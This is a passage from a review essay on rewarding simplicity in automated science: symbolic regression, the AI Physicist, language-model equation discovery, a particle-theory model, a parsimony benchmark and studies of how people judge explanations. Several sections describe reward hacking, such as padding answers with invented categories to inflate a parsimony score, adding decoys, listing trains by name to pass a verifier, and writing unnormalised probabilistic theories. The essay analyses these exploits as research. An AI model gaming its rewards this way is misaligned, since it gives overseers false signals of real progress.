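where H is the expansion rate and x is the factor by which the expansion has stretched a star's light on its way to us. The fraction 1/(1.87 − x) changes the sum by less than 0.2% for any x up to 1.5. At x = 1.87, which is within the range of the data, it makes the expansion rate infinite.

### A frontier of accuracy and complexity

A program can report the most accurate formula at each level of complexity instead of choosing a single formula. These formulas form a Pareto frontier, which means no other formula is both simpler and more accurate than any of them. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, gave their program data on how kinetic energy depends on mass, speed and the speed of light. It returned a frontier of four formulas, including mv²/2, which takes about 13.6 bits in the program's encoding, and Einstein's longer and more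 accurate formula.

At a tenth of the speed of light these two formulas differ by less than 1%, so noisy measurements could easily hide the greater accuracy of Einstein's. Udrescu and colleagues found that, in general, the exact formula lost accuracy as they added noise, until it no longer beat simpler approximations. Even so, their method recovered 73 of 100 physics formulas at the highest noise level they tested, where an earlier version had recovered none.

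*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that also keeps the best formula at each complexity. The traditional method adds a fixed penalty per node to the error. PySR instead penalises whichever complexity levels are currently crowded with formulas, so the search keeps exploring both short, rough formulas and long, accurate ones.

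PySR can pick one formula from the frontier by scoring each on how fast the logarithm of the error falls as complexity rises, as *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes. Suppose the error falls from 0.1 with five nodes to 0.001 with seven. The seven-node formula scores ln(100)/2, or about 2.3. If two more nodes reduce the error only to 0.0009, the nine-node formula scores about 0.05, so PySR chooses the formula with seven nodes.

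Desmond objects that nothing justifies this particular trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Counting nodes is also only one way to measure complexity. Cranmer lets users define their own measure, because a function familiar to a particle physicist may look very strange to someone who studies fluids.

### Formulas that beat the accepted law of expansion

A preference for simplicity helps only if the search reaches the right formula. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to remove both the luck of an evolutionary search and the arbitrary weighting of accuracy against simplicity. Their program tries every formula of up to ten nodes that can be built from a chosen set of operations, and ranks the results by description length. In a test on 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve, it found the exact formula, with seven nodes. According to Desmond, four other programs, including PySR, missed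 it, and a fifth found a needlessly long version.

They then used 32 measurements of the expansion rate, H, that astronomers had obtained from the ages of galaxies. The accepted law, the Friedmann equation, is H² = a + bx³, where a comes from dark energy and b from matter. Of 5.2 million formulas, 38 had a shorter total description than the accepted law on these measurements, and 36 did on the exploding-star data.

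The table shows five of the formulas for the galaxy data. Misfit is the description length of the data given the formula, and length is the description length of the formula and its fitted numbers. Both are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Each of the last three columns gives a score equal to misfit plus a weight times length, and the lowest score is best.

| Formula for H² | Misfit | Length | Weight 1 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.03 |
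| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ax² | 8.36 | 8.02 | 16.4 | 9.16 | 8.60 |
| a^(x^b) | 7.97 | 10.73 | 18.7 | 9.04 | 8.29 |
| ab^(−x) | 7.57 | 12.51 | 20.1 | 8.82 | 7.95 |
| a + bx³ (accepted law) | 7.28 | 16.24 | 23.5 | 8.90 | 7.77 |
| a + bx^c | 7.27 | 17.79 | 25.1 | 9.05 | 7.80 |

Minimum description length gives simplicity a weight of 1, at which ax² beats the accepted law by 7.12 nats, or odds of about 1,240 to 1. Among these five formulas, ax² wins at any weight above about 0.18, the exponential formula ab^(−x) between 0.18 and 0.08, the accepted law between 0.08 and 0.006, and the most flexible formula below that. No weight selects a^(x^b), although none of the other four is both shorter and more accurate. A reward that adds accuracy and simplicity therefore cannot select some formulas on the frontier between the two, whatever the weight.

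A developer could get the accepted law from this list by setting the weight to 0.03, but would have to know the law already to choose that weight. Even with that weight, the full set might contain a formula that scores better. The most flexible formula in the table ranks only 829th for fit.

Desmond doesn't conclude that the accepted law is wrong. At x = 2, ax² and the accepted law give expansion rates less than 2% apart, while the measurements have typical errors of about 20%. The formulas are hard to tell apart with these data, so the choice between them depends on their length. At x = 11, far outside the range of the data, their predictions differ by a factor of two.

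Bartlett and colleagues checked this explanation by simulating measurements from the accepted law. Their program needed about 1,000 measurements to rank the law first when the errors were 20%, but only ten when they were 5%. More data helps the longer law here, as it did with the student's falling balls, much as lowering the weight on complexity would.

The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the accepted law, because it counts the law's full length against only 32 measurements. Physicists derive the law from general relativity, which also explains many other facts. A description covering all of those facts together would need to include the theory only once, much as many programs share a function in DreamCoder's library.

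With even less data, the shortest description can be physically implausible. Theories of inflation, a brief burst of expansion in the early universe, have to match only three measured numbers. The exhaustive search chose exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) for the energy that drove inflation, where φ is the strength of a field. The formula has only six nodes, but Desmond thinks it unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. The program chose more reasonable formulas when it favoured combinations of operations that were common in a catalogue of published theories. This preference helps if the truth resembles what physicists have already proposed, but it counts against new ideas.

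### The AI Physicist

In *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, Wu and Tegmark (2018) simulated worlds in which a ball moves through regions with different forces, such as gravity or the pull of a spring. Their program, the AI Physicist, receives only the ball's positions. It trains several small networks at once, with a loss that pushes each one to specialise in the region it predicts best.

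The program then applies Occam's razor by replacing fitted numbers with nearby integers or fractions if that shortens the total description. Storing 1.4999917 takes about 33 bits at the program's usual precision, while 3/2 takes three. In one region, this step cut the law's description from 212.7 bits to 55.6 and slightly reduced the bits needed to describe its errors.

The program then unifies its laws by grouping those of similar length, keeping what they have in common, and putting adjustable parameters where they differ. One of the resulting master laws covers motion under any constant force. This kind of unification is closer to Kitcher's reuse of argument patterns than to Myrvold's measure, because the program compares formulas without testing whether one fact makes another more probable. Finally, the program stores its laws and tries them in new worlds.

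The table compares a standard neural network with two AI Physicists, one new and one already trained on other worlds. It gives medians over 40 worlds, except for the percentage solved.

| Result | Standard network | New AI Physicist | Experienced AI Physicist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worlds solved | 0% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Mean squared error | 10^−3.9 | 10^−14.0 | 10^−13.9 |
| Length of the learned laws (bits) | 11,339 | 199 | 199 |
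| Passes through the data to reach an error of 10⁻⁴ | 6,925 | 330 | 45 |
| Mean squared error with 10% of the data | 10^−3.2 | 10^−7.4 | 10^−10.5 |

The difference between the first two columns is enormous, but it can't all be attributed to the razor. Wu and Tegmark didn't test a version that specialised by region without simplifying its laws. They also built the worlds from simple laws, and counted a world as solved only if the program recovered every integer and fraction exactly, which favours a program that rounds its numbers.

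Experience mainly made learning faster. With 10% of the data it also reduced the error about a thousandfold, but with 5% it made almost no difference. Because the experienced program could reuse individual laws as well as merged ones, the results don't show how much unification contributed. The AI Physicist solved none of the harder worlds with a double pendulum, and its predictions there were about as inaccurate as the standard network's.

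### Language models that propose equations

A language model already knows much of science, so it may propose better formulas than random mutation does. However, it may also just remember famous equations. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 239 less familiar problems. Of these, 111 are known laws rearranged to solve for a different variable, and the rest combine familiar terms with invented ones. The best method at the time found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged laws.

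A close fit was a poor sign that a method had found the law. The table compares two methods, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on the rearranged laws.

| Method | Within 10% of every test value (% of laws) | Right form (% of laws) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LaSR | 50.5 | 6.3 |
| LLM-SR | 39.6 | 31.5 |

A reward for fit alone would have favoured LaSR. On the problems with invented terms, methods that more often found the right form also predicted better outside the training range.

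Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, put a simplicity term directly into the training signal. Their system, PiT-PO, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model during the search, with the reward

−α × log(error) − λ × number of nodes − penalties for breaking physical rules.

PiT-PO also penalises the model for writing terms that turn out to have very small coefficients. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, it found the right form for 34.2% of the rearranged laws, compared with 30.6% for LLM-SR using the same model. On the physics problems with invented terms, it found the right form for 11.4%, compared with 7.0% for LLM-SR.

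LLM-SR doesn't train its model, so the gains over it could come from training in general. Wang and colleagues ran a better test by removing the penalty on small coefficients. Errors rose substantially, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions widened. This is direct evidence that a simplicity reward can help during training. Removing the physical rules had a similar effect, and the researchers didn't test a version without the per-node penalty.

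A term with a small coefficient can still matter, because the coefficient's size depends on the units. If we measure speed in metres per second, relativity's first correction to the kinetic energy mv²/2 has a coefficient of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but the correction is important for fast particles.

### Albert and the top quark

*Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes Albert, a transformer with 25 million parameters that proposes whole theories. It writes each theory as a sequence of symbols that represent, for example, a force's symmetry, a particle's charge or an interaction. A grammar blocks any symbol that would make the theory malformed. Albert first learned to imitate 100,000 theories drawn at random from this grammar. It never trained on physics texts, so it couldn't have memorised the answer.

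The researchers gave Albert the symmetries of the Standard Model and the particles known before 1990, leaving out the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson. Albert then went through two stages of reinforcement learning, the first of which used three consistency rewards.

| Rule | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Anomaly cancellation: the particles' charges must balance, or quantum effects break the theory's symmetries | 5 if the imbalance A is zero, otherwise −ln(1 + the size of A) |
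| Unitarity: interactions must be weak enough for the usual approximations to work | −ln λ₄ if the largest coupling of a certain type, λ₄, is above 1, otherwise 0 |
| No exotic particles: experiments would already have found new particles with electric or colour charge and a mass m below about 100 GeV | Minus the number of powers of ten by which m falls short of 100 GeV, otherwise 0 |

The second stage rewarded agreement with a single measurement of the W boson's mass, 80.447 ± 0.042 GeV. A theory whose best prediction misses by s standard errors earns 10/(1 + e^(s−1)), so a perfect match earns 7.3 and a miss of three standard errors earns 1.2. Another term in the training objective penalised theories for resembling others in the same batch.

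Albert found six distinct theories after ten rounds of 32 candidates each, 320 in total. All six contained a particle with the charges of the top quark. The predicted top mass was 178.9 ± 5.0 GeV, and the modern measurement is 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV. This is impressive for a small model that trained for less than an hour on one chip. But the 320 candidates don't include those from the first stage, when Albert could have tried up to 6,400. The ±5.0 GeV is the spread across 100 runs of the program that fitted the masses. A single measurement can't determine both the top and Higgs masses, because a heavier Higgs boson can offset a heavier top quark. The spread therefore partly reflects where the program tends to stop.

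Alexander and colleagues say that the reward also "disfavors unnecessary field content", and they credit this pressure with suppressing needless extensions. But none of the published reward terms counts fields, interactions or parameters. Suppose Albert adds a heavy, neutral, spinless particle to a successful theory. The particle doesn't affect the anomaly because it has no spin, the rule about exotic particles doesn't apply because it is neutral, and unitarity is satisfied if its couplings are weak. The theory's agreement with the W mass need hardly suffer, since the new couplings can be close to zero, and it could improve because there are more parameters to adjust. The addition could even reduce the penalty for resemblance, because it makes the theory less like the others.

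The consistency rules and the W mass probably explain most of the result. In the Standard Model, the electric charges of the top quark's family sum to zero. The three colours of top quark contribute 3 × 2/3 = 2, the three colours of bottom quark contribute −1, the tau contributes −1 and its neutrino contributes 0. Without the top quark, the total is −2 and the anomaly doesn't cancel. Adding a random fermion would usually prevent the cancellation too, and lose at least 5 points.

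However, anomaly cancellation alone doesn't require a top quark. If the left-handed and right-handed bottom quark had identical charges, their contributions would cancel, and the same is true of the tau. That theory would have fewer particles than the Standard Model, so a parsimony pressure would favour it. Presumably the W mass or a rule of the grammar excluded it.

The grammar also limits a theory's size. A sequence can have at most 512 symbols, and the vocabulary has labels for only 15 groups of fields and 30 interactions. The vocabulary also includes error symbols for too many interactions, too many parameters and excessive length, although no published reward formula uses them. These limits exclude very large theories but don't favour the smaller of two theories that fit within them.

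Two other features may have unintentionally favoured small theories. First, each extra field takes more symbols to write, so any particular long theory probably started with a low probability, much as in Solomonoff's prior, and training penalised Albert for drifting too far from those initial probabilities. Second, the fitting program had at most 60 seconds and 1,000 attempts per theory, so it may have found worse fits for theories with many parameters.

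Alexander and colleagues could test whether a simplicity term helps by training one copy of Albert with an explicit penalty for each field and another without it, then counting the unnecessary fields in the theories each copy proposes. They report no such comparison, and they don't say how many unnecessary fields the six theories had.

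## Do language models find the simplest hypothesis, and can training improve this?

Researchers can invent a small world in which they know the simplest explanation in advance, then check whether a language model finds it and whether training makes this more likely. In physics, showing that a theory is the simplest one that works is hard because nobody can list all the alternatives.

### Invented categories with missing facts

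*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) introduces INABHYD, a benchmark built from trees of invented categories. In one question, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists, Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. The model is told that all three people are rainy and has to give hypotheses that would explain this. The simplest answer is that dalpists are rainy. A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, which explains the same observations with three hypotheses instead of one.

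A program makes each question by building a complete tree, hiding some of its facts and adding about three observations for each hidden fact. A hidden fact can be a property of a category, a person's membership in a category, or a link between two categories. Taller trees make harder questions. In questions with several hidden facts, trees of height 1 have on average 9 stated facts and 3 hidden ones, and trees of height 4 have about 47 stated and 6.6 hidden.

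Sun and Saparov count an answer as weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct only if it matches the hidden facts exactly. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3, on 100 questions per setting. With one hidden fact and a tree of height 1, every model scored above 80% on both measures. With several hidden facts, accuracy fell from above 80% at height 1 to below 50% at height 2 for nearly every model, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At height 4, the models still explained every observation in at least 20% of questions, but they hardly ever found the simplest set of facts.

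Reinforcement learning on checkable problems seems to help, since GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama 3 70B on both measures. But both still often explained nearly everything in the smaller trees without finding the simplest explanation, and their strong accuracy fell faster than their weak accuracy as the trees grew. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt improved strong accuracy on trees of height 3 and 4 when the examples came from trees of the same height. Examples from the easiest kind of question made no significant difference.

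Some of the models' mistakes were failures of parsimony. The models offered an observation as its own explanation, or said that every gomper is rainy and then added that every dropant is rainy, though the question had already said that dropants are gompers. Other mistakes were unrelated to parsimony, such as reversing a link between two categories or naming a category that wasn't in the question. The low strong accuracy is therefore only partly due to models neglecting simplicity.

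Sun and Saparov also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on questions with their correct answers. Its strong accuracy on new questions rose by 11 points at height 1 but by only 1.5 at height 4, and the smaller gain could be due to chance unless the test was large. The model learned by imitating correct answers, not from a reward for explanatory virtues. A small model can evidently learn from such examples to give the simplest explanation more often, at least on easy questions.

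### A parsimony score that favours padding

INABHYD also has a quality score, which could serve as a virtue reward. If an answer fails to explain every observation, it scores 0. Otherwise,

quality = average uses of the model's hypotheses / average uses of the hidden facts,

where a hypothesis's uses are the number of times it appears in the proofs of the observations. In Sun and Saparov's example, the hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Each has three uses, so their average is 3. Suppose a model finds the first two, but replaces the third with separate claims that rats are mammals (two uses) and that squirrels are mammals (one use), and adds that all cats are hairy (one use). Its five hypotheses have 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10 uses, an average of 2, so the quality is 2/3, or about 0.67.

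Three annotators chose the best and most concise of three answers to each of 100 questions. The quality score matched the majority choice 79% of the time, against 51% for a simple rule based on length. This is good evidence that the score works on the answers models happen to give. Training is a harder test, because it would push a model towards whatever answers score highest. The score's denominator is the same for every answer to a question, so a developer could leave it out and compute the reward without knowing the hidden facts.

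A model optimised against this score might learn to over-generalise. In another question, three gergits are moderate, and the hidden fact is that every gergit is moderate. Since gergits are dalpists, the hypothesis that all dalpists are moderate explains the same three observations and gets the same score. But it also implies that six other people are moderate, which nobody has observed. If the question had hidden two such facts, which gave the same property to two neighbouring categories and explained three observations each, a single broad rule would be used six times and score twice as high as the truth.

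Probability theory can distinguish the narrow rule from the broad one even though each is a single hypothesis. Only one of the 84 ways to choose three people out of nine picks exactly the three gergits. If the observations were a random sample of moderate people, they would therefore be 84 times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one. MacKay's argument against flexible theories also applies here, but counting hypotheses does not capture it.

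A model can also raise its score by adding unnecessary hypotheses, because the score averages how often hypotheses are used rather than counting them. Suppose the hidden facts are that dalpists are rainy, liquid and brown, with three observations of each. A model could invent a category, blickets, and propose that dalpists are blickets and that blickets are rainy, liquid and brown. All nine proofs would then use the claim that dalpists are blickets, which would raise the average.

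| Answer | Number of hypotheses | Average uses | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hidden facts | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| With one invented category | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| With a chain of two | 5 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| With a chain of ten | 13 | 7.6 | 2.5 |

Sun and Saparov list invented categories among the models' errors, but their stated formula doesn't penalise these categories. A developer could stop the padding by adding a fixed penalty for each hypothesis. The rules about gergits and dalpists would still be tied, and the easiest way to separate them would be to observe more dalpists.

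### Scoring explanations written in ordinary language

INABHYD's short sentences translate directly into logic, but most explanations don't. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) tried to score explanations of everyday events. Each question gave two possible causes or effects of an event. A model wrote an explanation for each in "if–then" steps, and the scoring system, IBE-Eval, chose the answer with the better explanation. The table shows how often choosing by each feature of the explanations gave the right answer, across three models from 2023 and two sets of questions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

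| Basis for choosing | What it measures | Right answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether a logic program can prove the conclusion from the premise | 51–55 |
| Parsimony (depth) | Number of rules in the proof | 53–67 |
| Parsimony (drift) | Number of nouns that weren't in the question or answer | 57–67 |
| Coherence | How strongly each "if" supports its "then" | 56–66 |
| Uncertainty | Amount of hedging, such as "probably" | 56–70 |
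| All features combined | Weighted sum, with weights fitted to a few examples | 70–77 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | Which explanation the model prefers | 43–63 |
| People | Which explanation they prefer | 90–100 |

Consistency was almost useless because the models could construct a valid argument for either answer. Parsimony was more useful. Explanations of wrong answers had about 6% more steps and introduced about 10% more new concepts, presumably because it takes extra assumptions to make an unlikely cause seem likely. Hedging was the best single predictor, but it isn't an explanatory virtue and probably reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. The other features combined still predicted the correct answer 68–73% of the time.

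IBE-Eval easily beat GPT-3.5 as a judge, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with current judges, which are far more capable. The models also had not been trained to score well on these features. A model rewarded for short, confident explanations could learn to write them for wrong answers too, and the features would then no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Training on other virtues

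Some later work only scores hypotheses. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* multiplies a hypothesis's fit by its simplicity, which falls linearly from 1 for the shortest hypothesis on the list to 0 for the longest. A hypothesis's simplicity therefore depends on the others on the list. Two hypotheses of 50 and 60 tokens get 1 and 0, but adding a third of 150 tokens raises the second to 0.9. A model that generated the whole list could raise a long hypothesis's score by adding a much longer decoy.

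In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce hypotheses that fit the observations, make predictions about many new inputs, and differ from one another in what they predict. A program can check all three qualities without knowing the right answer. Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. A lookup table fits but predicts nothing new, a rule that reverses the digits covers every whole number, and a rule that the output is always 1 covers any number. GEAR counts the last rule as the most general, whether or not it is true.

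He and colleagues built pairs of better and worse hypotheses from the GEAR criteria, which don't include simplicity, and trained models to prefer the better ones. With three attempts at each new problem, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 0.4% before training to 6.5% after. But the share of its hypotheses in a format that a computer could run also rose, from 15% to 97%, which probably explains much of the improvement. The reward for generality could hardly have contributed, since the model's hypotheses already had a perfect score on it before training.

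Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, added two virtues to a reward for correct answers:

reward = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3.

Coverage is the fraction of observed details that the model's reasoning accounts for. Direction is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and argues backwards, and 0.5 if mixed. Another AI model scores both. Salimi and colleagues trained four small models on 2,400 problems and tested them on 11 other tasks, including medical diagnosis and a murder mystery. All four did better on every task than copies rewarded only for correct answers, by 2.7 points on average.

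Adding coverage and direction together also worked better than adding either alone. One model's average accuracy was 50.6% with correctness alone, 51.1% with coverage added, 50.7% with direction added and 54.1% with both. This is better evidence for a virtue reward than GEAR provides, because the comparison changes only the reward. However, correctness still made up a third of the reward, and Salimi and colleagues didn't test the virtues without it. That model's largest gain, from 40.4% to 49.6%, was on a control task that didn't involve finding explanations, so the training may have taught it to read more carefully in general. A reward for coverage also doesn't penalize extra assumptions.

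According to the survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), researchers have barely explored reinforcement learning for this kind of reasoning, and most systems learn by imitating reference hypotheses. PiT-PO comes closer to testing a parsimony reward because it penalizes every node in an equation, but it doesn't test that reward in isolation. Penalizing the length of the whole response is different from rewarding parsimony, since a short response can still rest on many assumptions.

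Asking a model for a simple theory may not be enough to get one. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a minimal rule that picked out the eastbound ones. When the training reward checked only whether the rule labelled the given trains correctly, a model increasingly listed the eastbound trains by name. When the reward also required the rule to work after the trains had been renamed, this behaviour practically disappeared. The second reward produced general rules without a simplicity term, because a list of names fails once the trains are renamed.

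A developer could run a direct test on INABHYD by training one copy of a model to explain every observation, training another with an added penalty for each hypothesis, and comparing them on taller trees. The size of the penalty would matter, as a strong penalty on length ruined generalisation in Baek and colleagues' Neural Theorizer. The way the reward is calculated would matter too. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model according to the probability its theories assigned to the data, which is the quantity behind the Occam factor. The model learned to write theories whose probabilities didn't add up to 1.

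### Pricing a research idea in bits

Research ideas have no hidden list of correct hypotheses, but their description length can still be estimated. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measure how much help a language model needs to reach an idea from a paper it hasn't seen:

1. The model asks a multiple-choice question about the idea and gives each possible answer a probability.
2. A guide, which is another model that knows the idea, picks an answer. If that answer had probability p, the cost is −log₂ p bits.
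3. The model continues with further questions until it proposes an idea of its own.
4. A judge decides whether the proposal matches the original in its central object and mechanism, whatever the wording. If the judge doesn't accept it every time, that adds to the cost.

For example, when the question is which field the idea belongs to, a model might give computer vision a probability of 0.30. If the guide picks computer vision, that answer takes 1.74 bits to encode.

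The total number of bits, K, sets a minimum for the chance that the model would reach the idea without help. If the model sampled each answer from its own probabilities, its chance of making all the same choices as the guide would be the product of the probabilities it gave those choices. Its chance of producing a matching idea is therefore at least 2^(−K), the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives a program of K bits.

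Wen, Ma and Liang tested five models on 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, after removing any that a model could recall from the title. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits to reach a paper's idea, with a median of 69.9, and the medians for Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were less than 2 bits higher. Choosing at random among these three models reduced the median to 55.8 bits, because each found some ideas easier than the others did. Compressing a written summary of the idea with gzip took a median of 5,712 bits. At 69.9 bits, a model is guaranteed at least about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of reaching a particular idea without help, though the true chance could be much higher.

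Training can reduce the number of bits needed. GLM 5.3 and its predecessor, GLM 5.2, share the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. On a separate set of 40 papers, with a judge who required only the right research direction, the median fell from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3.

A low cost means an idea is predictable to a particular model. It doesn't mean the idea is simple in the usual sense, since the cost didn't correlate significantly with the length of either the paper or its summary. Nor does it mean the idea is true. The 87 papers were the top entries on a daily list, whether or not their results held up, and Wen, Ma and Liang acknowledge that they don't test whether a model knows which hypotheses are true. Developers who rewarded a low cost would be favouring ideas close to what the model already expects.

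## Do people's judgments of explanations track truth?

When no program can check an explanation, developers can ask people to rate it and train a reward model to predict the ratings. The reward model then learns to favor whatever people like in an explanation, whether or not it makes the explanation more likely to be true. Psychologists have measured some of these preferences, often by asking people to diagnose invented diseases in aliens so that they can't rely on medical knowledge.

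### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told students about an alien, Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. With no further information, 96% of the students said the most satisfying explanation was Tritchet's syndrome alone. This is reasonable if the diseases are about equally common. For example, if each independently affects one alien in 15, only one in 225 has both Morad's disease and a Humel infection.

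Lombrozo then made the two-disease explanation more probable. In the most extreme version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens have Tritchet's syndrome, 610 have Morad's disease and 620 have a Humel infection. About 504 should then have both Morad's disease and a Humel infection, ten times as many as have Tritchet's syndrome. Even so, 39% of the students preferred the single disease. In another experiment, students saw pictures of 75 aliens tested for each disease instead of reading the totals.

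The last column of the table shows what the percentages would be if people chose each explanation as often as it is true.

| Probability of one disease relative to two | Chose one disease after reading totals (%) | Chose one disease after seeing aliens (%) | Choices in proportion to probability (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 to 1 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| 9 to 10 | 89 | 59 | 47 |
| 1 to 2 | 67 | 56 | 33 |
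| 1 to 10 | 39 | 41 | 9 |

Lombrozo estimated that students who read the totals chose as if the single disease had started out about four times as probable as the pair, so the pair had to be about four times as probable before half of them would choose it. The factor could be from 2.3 to 6, and the estimate assumes that people choose explanations in proportion to their probability. In a later review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo notes that most students chose the pair only when it was ten times as probable.

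Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result, because the 69% of students who could calculate a joint probability didn't choose significantly differently from the rest. When the pair was one and a half times as probable as the single disease, 61% chose the single disease, but this fell to 17% when Lombrozo also told students how many aliens had both diseases. Asking for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one had less effect, and 46% still chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they don't know the probabilities.

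Choosing an explanation may also distort people's memory of the evidence. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable, students who saw the aliens and chose the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it. The other students estimated 8%, and the true figure was 7%. Lombrozo reports that such errors were larger when people explained the symptoms before recalling the frequencies, which suggests that explaining caused some of them. A rater who has already accepted a simple explanation may therefore judge the evidence for it poorly.

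### What people count as simple

A program that penalised every cause in an explanation would often disagree with people. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo asked people to choose between two explanations of a patient's symptoms, using invented diseases. In one, a single disease caused two others, which together produced the symptoms. In the other, the patient developed those two diseases independently. The first explanation has three causes but leaves only one unexplained, while the second has two and leaves both unexplained. Most people (83%) chose the first. When an additional cause didn't reduce the number left unexplained, only 44% chose the explanation that included it.

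That experiment had only 36 participants, but a second one with 291 gave similar results. Participants saw how often the diseases occurred together in 120 aliens, and still chose as if the explanation with fewer unexplained causes had a prior probability of 69%. People therefore seem to count the facts we have to take as given, which is roughly what Friedman wanted science to reduce. Training on their ratings could reward a model for inventing a deeper cause that appears to explain several others.

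However, people may prefer explanations that are easier to process, rather than those with fewer causes. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that the bias toward simple explanations disappeared when researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly, or when participants had already seen several similar scenarios, even though the number of causes stayed the same. A preference for ease of processing would be a serious problem for training, because a model can make a false theory easier to read without changing what it claims.

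### Probable and satisfying explanations

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 people to rate two explanations of an alien's symptoms, a single disease and a pair of diseases, on a 100-point scale. Some rated how probable each explanation was, and others rated how satisfying it was. Everyone also estimated how common the single disease and the pair were among aliens, and how likely each was to produce the symptoms.

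On average, people estimated that 33% of aliens had the single disease and 23% had the pair. If each disease affected 33% of aliens independently, only 11% would have any particular pair, so people probably overestimated how common the pair was. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* found the same kind of error. People still strongly preferred the simpler explanation, which had an advantage of about 28 points for both probability and satisfaction even after Vrantsidis and Lombrozo allowed for each person's own estimates.

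They then presented the estimates as facts to another 233 people. The simple explanation's remaining advantage fell to 13 points for probability, but only to 24 for satisfaction. Evidently, people enjoy simple explanations largely for reasons other than thinking them probable. Developers could reduce this bias by asking raters how probable an explanation is instead of how good it is. They could also give raters the relevant frequencies, although nobody has these for a new scientific theory.

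*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* argues from two studies with 766 people that people rely on simplicity in order to be accurate rather than to save effort. Their judgments can still be wrong, and Vrantsidis and Lombrozo expect the reliability of simplicity as a guide to vary dramatically with context.

### When simplicity misleads

*Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) gives an example of how one extra fact can reverse the right answer. An aeroplane has crashed. Either its landing system failed, which has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or its wings and engine both failed, which has a prior of 1 in 1,000,000. If either would certainly cause a crash, the first explanation is 1,000 times as probable as the second.

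Now suppose that black smoke came from the engine before the crash. If a crash with smoke is certain when the wings and engine fail, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance when the landing system fails, then wing and engine failure becomes ten times as probable as landing system failure. Preferring fewer causes is therefore sound when the causes are independent, rare and about equally common, and when each explanation accounts for the evidence equally well, but it can mislead if any of these conditions isn't met.

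Johnson and colleagues found that people partly allow for this. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases), participants averaged −2.19 when asked which was more common, but 1.41 when asked which was more likely to produce both symptoms. But participants in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's study thought the single disease was more likely to produce the symptoms. When Vrantsidis and Lombrozo repeated both versions, they got both results, and traced the difference partly to whether the wording suggested the symptoms occur independently.

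The preference for simplicity also depends on the subject. In another of Johnson and colleagues' experiments, this preference averaged 3.8 points out of 5 when diseases always caused their symptoms and between 2.5 and 3.0 when they usually, but not always, did. People also preferred simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones. A reward model trained mostly on ratings of physics explanations could therefore learn a weight for simplicity that the same raters would reject in economics.

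People sometimes prefer the more complex explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults on three arrangements of causes. They strongly preferred the simpler explanation when the causes explained two independent effects, but preferred the more complex one in one of the other arrangements. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains.

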